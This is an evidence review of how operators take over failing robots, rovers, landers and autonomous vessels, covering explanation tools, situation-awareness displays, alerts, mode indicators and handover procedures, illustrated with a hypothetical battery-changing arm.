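Crosscheck explains a schedule made on Earth, and the rover may not follow that schedule. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mission has used the tool in daily operations since soon after landing. At that stage, software on Earth scheduled the rover's sleep and heating. Agrawal and colleagues had also planned to use Crosscheck on records sent back from Mars, to explain why activities had failed on the rover.

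In 2025, Crosscheck was still used mainly to catch problems before a plan left Earth. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes other tools for finding out what happened on Mars. The SP Dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day, down to single activities, and includes detailed diagnostic data. AutoRML takes the plan the operators sent and replaces its times with those the rover reported. The operators get this "as-run" plan in the format they used to build the original, so they can easily compare the two.

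The as-run plan shows what the rover did and when. To find out why, operators have to consult the diagnostic data, and at first they needed help. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a temporary expert role that lasted roughly six months. The expert produced the as-run plan and knew how the planner behaved, which helped colleagues used to fixed timetables. More than 150 staff had also attended training sessions, which included over ten hours of material in total.

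Between October 2023 and early 2025, the new system accounted for 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports, and none forced the team to return to the old way of working. This suggests the operators understood the rover well enough to keep it safe and productive. These results don't measure how much of that understanding came from the tools rather than from the training or the expert, or how long the operators took to acquire it.

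Comparing the plan with what happened is also a less reliable way to find faults when a spacecraft has an onboard planner. A departure from the prediction is a warning sign when a spacecraft follows a fixed timetable, but *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) points out that one with an onboard planner can behave in many acceptable ways. The planner can also hide a weak component by working around it. If a rover's battery were losing capacity, the planner might postpone some activities and drop optional ones, and every activity that ran would still succeed. The Boeing 747's autopilot hid a failing engine in a similar way.

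Castano and colleagues proposed a Plan Reconstruction tool for spacecraft operators. Before sending a plan, the operators simulate many ways it might unfold. After the spacecraft has carried out the plan, the tool finds the simulations that most resemble what it did and overlays them on the real record. If the battery charge is lower than in those simulations, the operators know that something needs investigating, even if the spacecraft reported no fault.

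The team tested mock-ups of this and other tools with spacecraft operators during a several-day simulated mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. They concluded that operators could confidently interpret the spacecraft's decisions. But operators could be confident in a wrong interpretation, and a mock-up lacks the gaps and errors of real data.

Perseverance's operators also have more time than most people who take over a robot. They respond by sending a new plan, which takes an average of 6.5 hours to prepare, according to Waldram. The operator of a stopped arm may have only a few minutes, which is too little time to study that kind of dashboard. The arm's sequencing layer already records what it has tried, so a designer could start by showing a few lines from that record: which batteries the arm has moved, which grasp failed and what the software did next. Each line could open a 10-second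 clip of the event so the operator could check whether the sensors had been right.

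## Which displays of the robot's present state help?

An operator can learn from a log that the battery-changing arm missed its grasp an hour ago, but not whether a loose bolt is lying under the gripper now. The operator also needs to know whether the arm is working, what is controlling it and what it will do next. Displays exist for all of these, but researchers have tested displays of the surroundings most thoroughly, by counting collisions and missed failures. Much of the evidence for displays of control and intention is people's opinions of a prototype.

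### Putting the camera picture on the map

Many remote robots send back video and a map, which the operator sees in separate windows and must match wall by wall. The video also leaves out anything beside the camera or too close to it. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) reports that operators often think the robot has passed through a doorway when it is still short of it, because the door frame has left the picture and they can see the next room. If a safeguard then stops the robot, the operator cannot see why.

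*Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) describes a display that combines the map and video windows into one three-dimensional scene. The computer draws the obstacles on the map as solid walls, places a model of the robot among them and shows the scene from slightly above and behind the robot. The video appears on a panel in the scene, in the direction the camera is pointing. Nielsen and his colleagues compared this display with separate windows in a series of experiments.

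| Task | People | Average time, separate windows | Average time, 3-D scene | Collisions with the 3-D scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route (simulated) | 32 | 249 s | 212 s | 87% fewer |
| Follow a set route (real robot) | 8 | 553 s | 270 s | 93% fewer |
| Explore and map a room (simulated) | 60 | 272 s | 178 s | 66% fewer |
| Look for flags with a fixed camera (simulated) | 88 | 249 s | 181 s | 63% fewer |
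| Look for flags with a movable camera (simulated) | 88 | 250 s | 157 s | 91% fewer |

The mapping result probably understates the benefit of the 3-D scene, because the times and collisions include only people who finished. Of the 30 people using separate windows, 17 failed to finish, often because they had driven the robot into a wall and could not get it out, compared with 9 of 30 using the 3-D scene.

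The route-following result may overstate the benefit of the 3-D scene. That version also compensated for the communication delay by moving the model robot as soon as the operator gave a command, and this prediction may account for some of the improvement. But in a later experiment without prediction, 18 people still finished a maze 19% to 27% faster with the 3-D scene, at delays of up to one second. With the 3-D scene, they were about as fast as they were with separate windows and half a second less delay.

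The 3-D scene helped less when people had to search as well as steer. In a real building, 18 people found no more hidden objects with it than without it, and took about as long overall.

Bruemmer and colleagues, including Nielsen, tried replacing the video with a 3-D map. They asked 64 visitors to a science museum to explore an arena with a real robot for three minutes. Everyone had a flat map, and half also had video while the other half had the 3-D map. Both groups explored about the same amount of the arena, but those with the 3-D map moved the joystick less and made fewer attempts to drive in a direction that the robot's safeguard had already blocked (an average of 11.0 against 14.3). The video travelled mostly over the building's wired network, which made its quality unusually high, so poor reception doesn't explain the difference.

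These experiments are good evidence that a 3-D map helps people steer. They are weaker evidence about takeovers, because the participants drove from the start and never had to work out what a robot had been doing. The researchers also measured driving rather than awareness. A map that shows where the robot has been would presumably help an operator taking over even more, but that operator is less likely to notice if the map is wrong.

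### A picture that can expose an error

A robot's map display shows its calculated position. If the calculation is wrong, the display can look normal while the robot is somewhere else. In *Effects of Synthetic and Enhanced Vision Technologies for Lunar Landings*, Kramer, Norman and colleagues tested whether pilots would notice such an error before landing on the Moon.

Eight pilots each flew 20 approaches in a NASA simulator. In the landing runs, an autopilot flew the spacecraft down to 50 metres, where the pilot took over and landed by hand. The pilots used four displays. The basic one showed instruments and symbols but no terrain. The second added a computer-drawn landscape from a stored map, positioned using the spacecraft's own navigation. The third instead showed a simulated infrared camera picture, with red circles around hazards that a laser scanner had detected. The fourth combined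 the stored landscape with the sensor information.

On normal runs, the pilots landed within a metre of the target with every display. Kramer and her colleagues also introduced failures without warning the pilots. In one, a navigation error steered the spacecraft toward a hazardous spot 136 metres short of the landing site and 61 metres to the left. A pilot who noticed could choose a new site.

| Display | How pilots ranked it for awareness | What happened after the navigation error |
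|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | Lowest | Pilots missed the error or chose another hazardous site |
| Stored landscape | Middle | Pilots missed the error or chose another hazardous site |
| Sensor picture | Middle | Every pilot noticed and chose a safe site |
| Both combined | Highest | Every pilot noticed and chose a safe site |

The pilots ranked the stored landscape and the infrared picture equally for situation awareness, but only the infrared picture helped them recover. The stored landscape moved with the faulty navigation, so it matched the instruments. The infrared picture did not depend on the navigation, so it could reveal the error.

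After the runs with the navigation error, the pilots also rated their own awareness with SART. Their scores did not differ significantly between displays, even though some pilots had landed in a hazardous area and others had avoided it. This fits the known weakness of self-ratings, but with only 16 such runs, the test could have missed a real difference. On direct questions about hazards, pilots did better with the sensor displays than with symbols alone.

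Detection was easier in the experiment than it would be on the Moon, because a ring 60 metres across marked the landing site and the simulated sensors had no faults. The red circles also showed pilots which alternative sites to avoid, so the safe recoveries were not due to the infrared picture alone. Even so, an all-or-nothing difference in recovery is much stronger evidence than a preference.

The on-screen wireframe model of the battery-changing arm has the same weakness as the stored landscape. It depends on the joint sensors, so a faulty sensor would put the model's elbow in the wrong place, and the operator would have no reason to doubt the model. A camera view of the real elbow would reveal the error.

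Awareness can also improve without a matching improvement in performance when researchers measure awareness with questions during the task. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people supervised two simulated ground vehicles and took over when one needed help. Between two missions, some of them reviewed a replay with colour-coded information about the vehicles' autonomy. Their awareness scores improved more than the scores of people who reviewed a plain recording or a spoken account, at least among those who had started with low scores, but their performance did not improve significantly more.

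### The robot's own condition

A good view of the surroundings may not show that the robot itself is in trouble. When Pagliara and colleagues' bolting arm collided with itself, the collision went unnoticed. A message that two parts of the arm were touching would have required less interpretation than the camera view and force feedback.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) tested what such a message should contain. People without robotics expertise had to identify why a robot had stopped and choose how to get it going again. They did best when the explanation listed the steps the robot had just completed and described what had prevented the next one. On the battery-changing arm, such a message might read: "Handle located. Gripper lowered. Grasp failed because a cable covers the handle." In a second study, explanations generated automatically from the robot's state worked as well as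 ones the researchers had written by hand. Neither result covers faults that the robot's software fails to detect.

An alert is simpler, since it only has to draw attention to a robot that may need help. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested one with 24 people who watched videos representing a fleet of three, five, seven or nine driverless cars. The participants looked for stuck cars and assigned them to another operator. The border of each video was green while the car was moving, amber once it had stood still for 10 seconds, and red when the car's software could not tell whether it would be able to move again. The participants could also see a timer and a short message giving the reason for the stop.

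In each 15-minute trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert during one car's last stop. Half of these cars needed help, and the other half were stopping for an ordinary reason. People intervened more often without the alert, both when a car needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected people to overlook more of the stuck cars.

The result suggests that the alert changed how willing people were to intervene, not how well they recognised a stuck car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators with the alert intervene for 60% of stuck cars and 10% of cars that are merely waiting, while operators without it intervene for 80% and 25%. The d′ measure that Marquez and Ramirez used for lunar pilots would be about 1.5 in both cases. Operators without the alert would suspect a problem more readily, but they would be no better at telling the two kinds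 of stop apart.

Bogg and Birrell think people feel a growing pressure to act when a car stands still, and that an amber border relieves it by suggesting that the car's software is handling the stop. Participants did intervene more often during longer stops (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants said they could not tell whether the passengers were making progress, and some asked for a camera inside the car.

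Another possible explanation is that participants intervened because the green border looked like a malfunction. They had learned to associate green with a moving car, but without the alert the border stayed green around a stationary one. Also, the alert was missing only at the end of a trial, when people may have behaved differently anyway.

Under either explanation, adding an alert may not fix poor awareness. An alert can prevent needless takeovers, which matters when one operator looks after many robots. But the reassurance it gives may also delay a takeover that the robot needs. Engineers testing an alert should therefore count both the faults that operators miss and the healthy robots they interrupt.

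Text messages had an even stronger influence. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a car's message requested help, and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on messages this way is efficient if the software can detect when it needs help, but dangerous otherwise. Bogg and Birrell recommend sending a confirming message when the car is behaving as expected and no message when its software is uncertain. But on a remote robot, a missing message could also mean that the radio link has failed. The arm's screen could avoid this ambiguity by showing what the software is waiting for and for how long, such as "waiting for permission to lift, 40 seconds", along with the time of the last update.

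### What is in control

An operator can know that the arm is healthy and still not know whether the joystick will move it. The usual remedy is a mode indicator, which shows the active mode with a label, light or colour. *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, a study of automated cars, defines mode awareness as understanding both the mode and the responsibilities that come with it. By that standard, "manual" is a poor label for the arm. "You are moving the arm; joint protection on; battery removal paused" would give the operator a much better idea of what to do and what to expect. It would also avoid similar labels such as "supervised" and "supervisory", both of which Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found on robot displays.

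Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts in remote operation which of 57 pieces of information an operator needs. Four of the experts considered remote assistance, in which the operator guides the car with high-level commands, such as points to drive to. The only items that all four rated as necessary while the operator was guiding the car were who has control, which method of control is in use, the car's speed and the camera picture.

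Wolf and Diermeyer then built a clickable prototype whose display changed from green to blue when the car needed human input. The 36 people who tried it rated the two control indicators 1.47 and 1.28 out of 2, lower than the experts had. Wolf and Diermeyer suggest this was because the participants never had to use the indicators. The study did not test whether participants could tell who was in control, so the case for these indicators rests on the experts' experience.

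A safeguard needs its own indicator because it can override the joystick without changing the mode. The Idaho National Laboratory software that Bruemmer and colleagues used drew a red oval beside the robot's wheels in any direction where an obstacle blocked movement. When a command had no effect, the operator could see that the cause was the safeguard and not a broken motor. Operators sometimes overlooked the ovals, so the designers also made the joystick resist movement in the blocked direction and vibrate if the operator kept pushing. The warning light proposed for the Rolland wheelchair would have shown only that the software had intervened, whereas the ovals also show where the obstacle is.

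Sometimes changing the robot's behaviour works better than adding another indicator. In an early version of the Idaho software, a robot that got stuck started a routine to free itself, and video recordings showed confused operators struggling against it for control. The designers changed the software to ask for permission first. An operator who has just given permission does not have to learn of the mode change from the display. This works for a robot that is already stuck and can wait for an answer, but not for a safeguard that has to act at once.

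### What the robot will do next

A planned-path display draws the robot's intended route on the map or camera image. For the arm, a faint outline of the gripper moving down into the bay could warn the operator that pressing "resume" will start another grasp. The experts in remote assistance rated the predicted path 1.75 out of 2 for the phase when the operator is guiding the car, and the people who tried Wolf and Diermeyer's prototype rated it 1.56.

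A path is only part of what an operator needs in order to foresee trouble. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model for the US Army of what an autonomous system should reveal about itself. They call this transparency, and it has three levels:

1. **What the system is doing.** Its current state, goals and proposed actions. For example, the arm is removing the third battery and is about to lower the gripper.
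2. **Why.** Its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account. The gripper closed to four millimetres, which is narrower than the handle, so the software is repeating the grasp.
3. **What it expects to happen.** The likely outcome, the chance of success and any uncertainty. The next attempt will probably fail as well, because the handle has moved.

The levels resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe information on a screen, while Endsley's describe what a person knows. A screen can show all three levels to an operator who doesn't understand any of them. Chen and colleagues think an operator can sometimes skip a level. Someone with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely result, and can ask for the reasons later.

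*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) classifies the same display differently, giving the projected path of a cleaning robot as an example of level 3. In the original model, a proposed action belongs to level 1 and its predicted consequence to level 3. The difference matters for a takeover because a line showing where the arm will go does not necessarily show that it will hit a pipe.

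Another failure in Kramer and colleagues' lunar experiment shows why operators need to see the consequence of the robot's present state. Faulty guidance directed the spacecraft towards rising ground, and the autopilot followed it correctly. A pilot who only checked that the spacecraft was on its commanded path would have found nothing wrong. The pilots had to compare their direction of flight with the terrain. All of them recognised the danger with every display and pressed the abort button, but one pilot, using the sensor picture, pressed it too late and hit the ground. That pilot had learned in training how long the spacecraft took to start climbing, but had to allow for that delay while watching the terrain approach. A marker for the last safe moment to abort might have prevented the crash, though the experiment did not test one.

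Chen and her co-authors do not expect more transparency always to increase trust. A good display should make the operator trust an unreliable robot less, and so intervene when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that people's performance improved consistently across the group's studies as the systems became more transparent. This is encouraging, but the same group proposed the model, and better performance on a task with a working system does not guarantee a better takeover from a failing one.

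The model also gives designers little help in choosing between a line on the map, a sentence and a sound. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) criticises transparency frameworks in general for this, and notes that earlier studies of shared control tested each display as part of a particular controller. If the robot's behaviour changes along with the display, nobody can tell which change helped. The experimenters therefore kept the control software the same and varied only how much of the robot's internal state people received and in what form.

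### The cost of more information

Each of these displays takes up screen space and some of the operator's attention. The operator near Nogales got a correct engine-out warning within seconds, but the screen was too crowded for it to stand out. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with transparency because the operator has more to read, although the software can offset some of this by making predictions the operator would otherwise have to work out.

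One of Nielsen and colleagues' experiments measured how a second source of information affects performance. In simulated mazes, 24 people using separate windows finished fastest with the map alone. Adding the video slowed them down, apparently because they looked at it when the map was more useful. In real corridors, where 21 people drove, adding a separate map window to the video did not make them faster. With the 3-D scene, adding video did no harm in the simulated mazes, and in the real corridors people did better with both sources than with either one. The effect of a second source therefore depends on whether the operator has to combine the information mentally. Consistent with this, terrain pictures overlaid with flight symbols did not significantly increase the workload ratings that the lunar pilots gave after each run.

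Video also needs a fast connection. In the museum experiment it used 3 million bits per second, while the whole interface with the 3-D map used 64,000. A robot in a bunker or a collapsed building may be able to send only the map. An operator without video loses a way to check the map for errors, so an occasional still picture could be worth the wait.

Designers could also show information only when the operator needs it. Operators seem to need more information while getting oriented than while driving. In Wolf and Diermeyer's study, the five experts who considered remote driving rated an explanation of the car's behaviour at 1.4 out of 2 during the transition to human control, but only 0.6 once the operator was driving. They also rated remaining energy and the number of occupied seats highest during the transition.

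Wolf and Diermeyer tested two versions of a prototype display. One showed the same 29 items throughout, and the other showed fewer while the car was driving itself. People finished the task in 65 seconds on average with the changing display and 77 seconds with the fixed one, and rated the changing display as easier to use. But everyone used the fixed display first, then repeated the same scenario with the changing one, so practice could explain both results. A third of the participants saw no difference between the two versions, and four complained that the displays contained too much information for the task.

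## Which handover procedures return control safely?

An operator can have excellent displays and still take over badly. Near Nogales, the engine shut down because the pilot switched consoles without first matching the lever positions. A handover procedure can prevent such mistakes by putting the steps in a fixed order. For the battery-changing arm, the order might be as follows.

| Step | On the arm | What can happen without it |
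|---|---|---|
| Detect the need | The software registers a failed grasp | The arm keeps trying, or stops without anyone knowing |
| Reach a safe state | The arm stops clear of the bay | The operator has to act before understanding the problem |
| Request help, with a reason | "Grasp failed; a cable covers the handle" | The operator has to search for the problem |
| Orient the operator | The screen shows a short log and a clip of the grasp | The operator fixes the wrong thing |
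| Match the controls | The software aligns the joystick with the gripper | The arm jumps when the operator takes hold |
| Transfer named functions | The operator gets the gripper; joint protection stays on | Two controllers command the gripper, or none does |
| Confirm who has control | The screen shows "You are moving the arm" | The operator waits for the software, or fights it |
| Return control | The software inspects the bay and replans | The arm acts on an outdated picture of the bay |

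Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly one or two at a time. Support for the others comes from accidents, small trials and engineering judgement.

### When should the robot ask for help?

The simplest rule is to request help after a fixed number of failures. Sellner and colleagues gave their frame-building robots a more flexible one. Before each attempt at a step, the software estimated how long the step would take if it made the attempt itself, and how long if a person did. It then chose whichever was quicker. Each estimate had the form

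T = p × t₁ + (1 − p) × (t₂ + T′)

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, t₁ is how long a successful attempt takes, t₂ is how long a failed one takes, and T′ is the expected time to finish the step after a failure. The software took these values from past attempts. It used separate values for attempts that followed a failure, because one failure tended to predict another.

In a hypothetical example, a person always succeeds and takes 120 seconds. The software takes 60 seconds when it succeeds and 90 when it fails, and its first attempt works 80% of the time. If the person takes over after a failure, the expected total time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (90 + 120) = 90 seconds. This is less than 120, so the software should try first. If it fails and its chance of success drops to 50%, the expected time for a second attempt is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (90 + 120) = 135 seconds. This is more than 120,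 so the software should ask for help.

If the person first needs 40 seconds to get oriented, the person's time becomes 160 seconds and the software's 155, so the software should try once more instead. Sellner and colleagues pointed out that their replay experiment provides the numbers needed to account for this delay.

The rule counts only time, so for an arm that might break something, it would also need to include damage. It doesn't account for how busy the person is, so several robots could request help at once and then stand idle while the person deals with them one by one.

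No such rule helps with a failure that the software doesn't detect. This is a particular problem for robots that run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements, because the network has no separate check that a grasp has worked. Moletta, Welle and colleagues (*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, 2025) measured how far the robot's current observations lay from those in its training data. They found this distance useful for spotting likely failures but left the decision to take over with the operator.

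In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict when a robot needs a takeover. They trained it on moments when a person watching the robots had called for one. The network can therefore learn from that person's experience, but presumably also learns any tendency they have to step in too early or too late.

### Help on request or intervention at will

Sellner and colleagues also tested who should be able to start a takeover. They compared four arrangements. In one, the robots worked alone, and in another, a person steered them by remote control throughout. In the other two, which the team called sliding autonomy, the person helped when the software requested it, and in one of these the person could also step in at will.

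The team had hoped to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training the trainees were still three times slower than experts, so the two users were members of the project. In each run, the robots attached both ends of one beam to connectors.

The robots succeeded in 75% of 24 runs when working alone, and users succeeded in 96% of 24 runs by remote control. The remote-control runs took much longer, with averages of 729 to 911 seconds, compared with 437 to 492 seconds for the arrangements with some autonomy. Sliding autonomy was about as fast as the robots alone, and users rated its workload at roughly half that of remote control.

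The percentages correspond to six failures and one failure. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the experiment is only modest evidence that people made the robots more reliable.

Success generally rose as the person became more involved, from robots working alone, to robots asking for help, to the person intervening at will, to remote control. However, one user did no better when the robots could ask for help than the robots did alone. Sellner and colleagues explained that help on request adds little if the software recognises few of its own failures. The other user found help on request frustrating, probably because the software interrupted so often.

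The two kinds of sliding autonomy also differed in how much the users could see. During help on request, their screens were off and they did another task until they heard a call for help. During intervention at will, they watched continuously and were told to intervene whenever they could do a step faster. The higher success rate may therefore have come from watching the robots rather than from being allowed to interrupt them.

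A person who can interrupt at will may also do so unnecessarily. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot would cover.

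Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, while experts gave the robot more time to free itself. After novices intervened, the robot did not cover significantly more area than it did alone (p = 0.13), but interventions by intermediate and expert users did help. Novices were still as confident as experts, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, although only 19 people gave usable ratings.

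Only five of the participants were experts. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four tunnels as if four different people had watched them, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. But in one tunnel the robot did not get stuck until near the end, when it turned back into a passage it had already explored. It had no obvious reason to request help, and only a few people noticed the mistake. A robot that requests help therefore still needs someone who can interrupt it, preferably someone who knows how long the robot usually takes to recover.

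### When the software can take control too

In the experiments by Sellner and Jiang, the person had to decide when to step in. Manolis Chiou's group at the University of Birmingham also studied software that can take control from a person who is struggling or has stopped steering.

Chiou and colleagues first studied operator-initiated switching, in which only the person can change the level of autonomy. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 23 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. They could steer with a joystick, or click on a map and let the robot drive itself. In one part of the maze, artificial noise degraded the robot's laser scanner readings. In another, participants had to decide whether pairs of drawings showed the same object, which left them little attention for driving.

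Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin then tested mixed-initiative switching, in which both the operator and the software can change the level of autonomy, in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (2021). They ran one experiment in the same maze with 16 of the earlier participants, and another in a university building with a real robot and 12 people. The table gives the average time to finish.

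| Who could switch | Simulation, 2016 | Simulation, 2021 | Real robot, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; joystick only | 430 s | – | 366 s |
| Nobody; robot drove itself | 484 s | – | – |
| Operator only | 414 s | 419 s | 328 s |
| Software only | – | 392 s | – |
| Operator or software | – | 374 s | 350 s |

Operator-initiated switching performed better than either single mode in the first simulation. It averaged 0.6 collisions, against 2.4 with the joystick alone, and most of the joystick collisions happened while people were looking at the drawings. The maze favoured switching because the noise and the drawings never came at the same time, so whenever the robot or the operator had trouble, the other could drive. In a real emergency, smoke might block the robot's sensors just as the operator has to answer the radio.

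The mixed-initiative software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed it should have had if nothing were wrong. It kept a running average of the gap, so that a brief pause would not trigger a switch:

new average = 0.06 × current gap + 0.94 × old average

The software switched control when this average reached about 0.07 metres per second, a threshold based on when operators had switched in the 2016 experiment. If the gap stays at 0.1 metres per second, as when the robot is standing still, the average takes about 20 updates to rise from zero to the threshold. The software did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably trying to get out of a corner.

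In the simulation, people finished fastest when both they and the software could switch, and they reported less workload than when only the operator could. However, the operator-only results came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The advantage over software-only switching is more convincing because participants did both kinds of run in the later experiment, in varied order. When both could switch, the software made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run.

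The advantage disappeared on the real robot. Operator-only switching was significantly faster than the joystick, but mixed-initiative switching did not differ significantly from either.

The main reason seems to have been a conflict over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others were easing the robot past a box that wasn't on its map. The software registered a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving. The operators switched back because they had not finished. The mixed-initiative runs, in which the software could also switch, averaged 15 switches, against 9 when only the operator could. Some participants found the software intrusive. It waited a couple of seconds after each switch before it could make another, but that was too short to prevent the conflict.

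People whose runs included more switches by the software also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). The conflict may have slowed them down, or the software may have intervened more often because they were already slow.

Chiou and colleagues concluded that such software needs more information about what the operator is trying to do. Until it has that information, it might be safer to let the software stop the robot and request help, but not resume its own plan while the operator is in the middle of a movement. This would lose some of the benefit seen in the simulation, where the software could keep the robot going while the operator was busy.

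### A safe state, when stopping is not enough

A battery-changing arm can usually stop and wait, but a boat that stops next to a fire may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships requires a ship outside its permitted operating conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately.

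In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) developed software to keep a small vessel safe between the alert and the takeover. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text, chooses one of up to 15 short paths over open water or makes the vessel hold its position.

At least 11 people judged the options in each of 40 harbour scenes, which included fires, divers' flags and people in the water. At least 60% of the judges found holding position acceptable in only 45% of the scenes. The best model chose an acceptable option in 68% of them, but with so few scenes, its advantage over holding position is uncertain.

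In simulations of ten scenes with a fire, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire within a minute, while keeping to the original course brought it 4.3 metres closer. That minute excludes the time the model took to choose, typically about 16 seconds. A vessel heading for danger would need a simpler response during that time, such as slowing down.

### How to warn the operator, and how early

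A request for help has to reach an operator who may be looking at something else. The best evidence on warning channels comes from cars. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) report three test-track experiments with prototype automated cars. The most effective ways of handing control to the driver included a non-visual signal.

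This probably applies to robot operators too, because a light on one screen is easy to miss while looking at another. Sellner's users, whose screens were off, depended entirely on sound. Whenever Chiou and colleagues' software switched the level of autonomy, it sounded an alarm, named the new level in a synthetic voice, and displayed a message on the screen. They did not test these signals separately, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

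An alarm can attract attention, but it takes words to explain why the alarm sounded, as the single tone at Nogales showed. The message should be short. In Christensen and colleagues' trial, operators under time pressure preferred brief phrases to dense text.

An earlier warning gives the operator more time to respond. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study of remote ship supervision by Veitch and colleagues (2024), in which people did materially worse at takeovers when they had 20 seconds to respond instead of 60. They also did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Another experiment Christensen and colleagues cite suggests that taking over an automated inland vessel can require more than 20 seconds even in simplified conditions. If so, a 20-second warning would be too short for many operators.

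These figures are for ships, so the time budget for a robot arm would have to come from tests with the arm's own operators.

### Five handovers on the water

Christensen and colleagues tested the full sequence, from alert to operator takeover, on a real vessel in five sessions. In each session, they manually raised an alert near a diver's flag. The software chose a path and displayed it with a short reason, and the vessel began to follow it. An operator on shore then took control with a joystick, drove the vessel to a dock and stopped. The vision-language model used in these sessions took about 30 seconds to choose a path.

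The operators thought aloud during the run and answered questions afterwards. They needed a display that always showed the mode and who had control. They found it hard to divide their attention between the map and the camera picture. They wanted the hazard's distance and direction, the vessel's path and a recommended route drawn on the camera picture. They also wanted to know when the software had last detected the hazard.

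A replay shows what has happened, but the orientation step should also show where the danger is now and how old that information is. The operator needs this before taking the controls because steering uses up attention, as it did for Hainley's lunar pilots.

The trial shows that the chain can work on real equipment, but not that it works reliably, because all five sessions used the same scenario. It also doesn't show that operators understood the situation, because nobody scored their awareness. The hand-raised alert bypassed the first step, detecting the need for a handover.

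### Clearing old commands

Learned policies complicate handover. In Zhai and colleagues' system, a central computer sends each robot its movements in batches, so a robot may still have movements left to execute when an operator takes over.

Suppose a batch contains 2 seconds of movement and the operator takes over after half a second. The remaining 1.5 seconds of commands are stale, because the software calculated them for a situation that the operator wants to change. If the robot put the operator's commands at the end of the queue, the gripper would carry on towards the obstacle for 1.5 seconds before responding. If it paused the queue, the old movements might resume when the operator let go, even though the arm had moved.

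Zhai and colleagues' robots discard the old commands as soon as the takeover signal arrives. They then wait in standby until the command stream from the operator's virtual-reality headset synchronises with the robot, and human control begins. The takeover signal has priority over new commands from the policy, so the policy cannot start moving the arm again during the changeover.

The system has twelve robots and two people. One person stays on the floor, watches the robots and presses a key when a robot needs a takeover. The other, a teleoperator, selects which robot will receive commands and steers it remotely. The software sends the teleoperator a notification and the robot's camera picture.

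Dividing the work between a floor operator and a teleoperator saves the teleoperator from walking between robots, but it separates the person who saw the problem develop from the person who has to fix it. A notification and a live picture may not show the teleoperator why the floor operator stepped in. A one-word message such as "slipping" could help, if the floor operator has time to send it.

### Matching the controls

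Even with the old commands gone, the operator's hand may not be where the robot's controls expect it. If the arm copies the position of a hand-held controller directly, and the controller is 12 centimetres to the left of the matching position, the arm will jump 12 centimetres when the operator takes over. The software can avoid this by counting only movements made after the takeover:

arm target = arm position at takeover + scale × (hand position now − hand position at takeover)

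The bracketed term is zero at the moment of takeover, so the arm stays where it is. Synchronising the headset's data, as Zhai and colleagues do, keeps the commands current but does not by itself align the hand with the gripper.

Moletta and colleagues avoid most of the problem by sending the arm the speed of the operator's hand instead of its position, so the operator can take over with the controller anywhere within reach. The speeds of the hand and arm can still differ. If the arm is moving at 10 centimetres per second and the operator's hand is still, the arm will stop abruptly unless the software slows it gradually.

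Levers and switches also need to match, so Carrigan and colleagues wanted the Predator's system to block a transfer until the levers matched. Pagliara and colleagues expected automatic alignment to speed up takeovers of their bolting arm. Automatic alignment could also make takeovers safer, but none of these experiments compared takeovers with and without it.

### From a standstill or in motion?

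In Moletta and colleagues' procedure, the operator takes over while the robot is moving. The operator watches the robot work and squeezes a trigger on the controller when the robot is about to make a mistake. The operator's movements immediately override the policy's, and releasing the trigger returns control to the policy.

This is quick, and it suits tasks where stopping would cause trouble, such as pouring a liquid. But it works because the operator was already watching that one robot, so they know what it was doing and why they want to intervene. Someone answering an alarm lacks this knowledge and would have to gain it while steering.

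If the robot can stop safely, an operator who has not been watching should take over from a standstill. This gives the operator time to look at the log, check the elbow and match the controls. Stopping loses some production time, but that matters little for an arm that changes batteries. An operator who has been watching can reasonably take over while the robot is moving.

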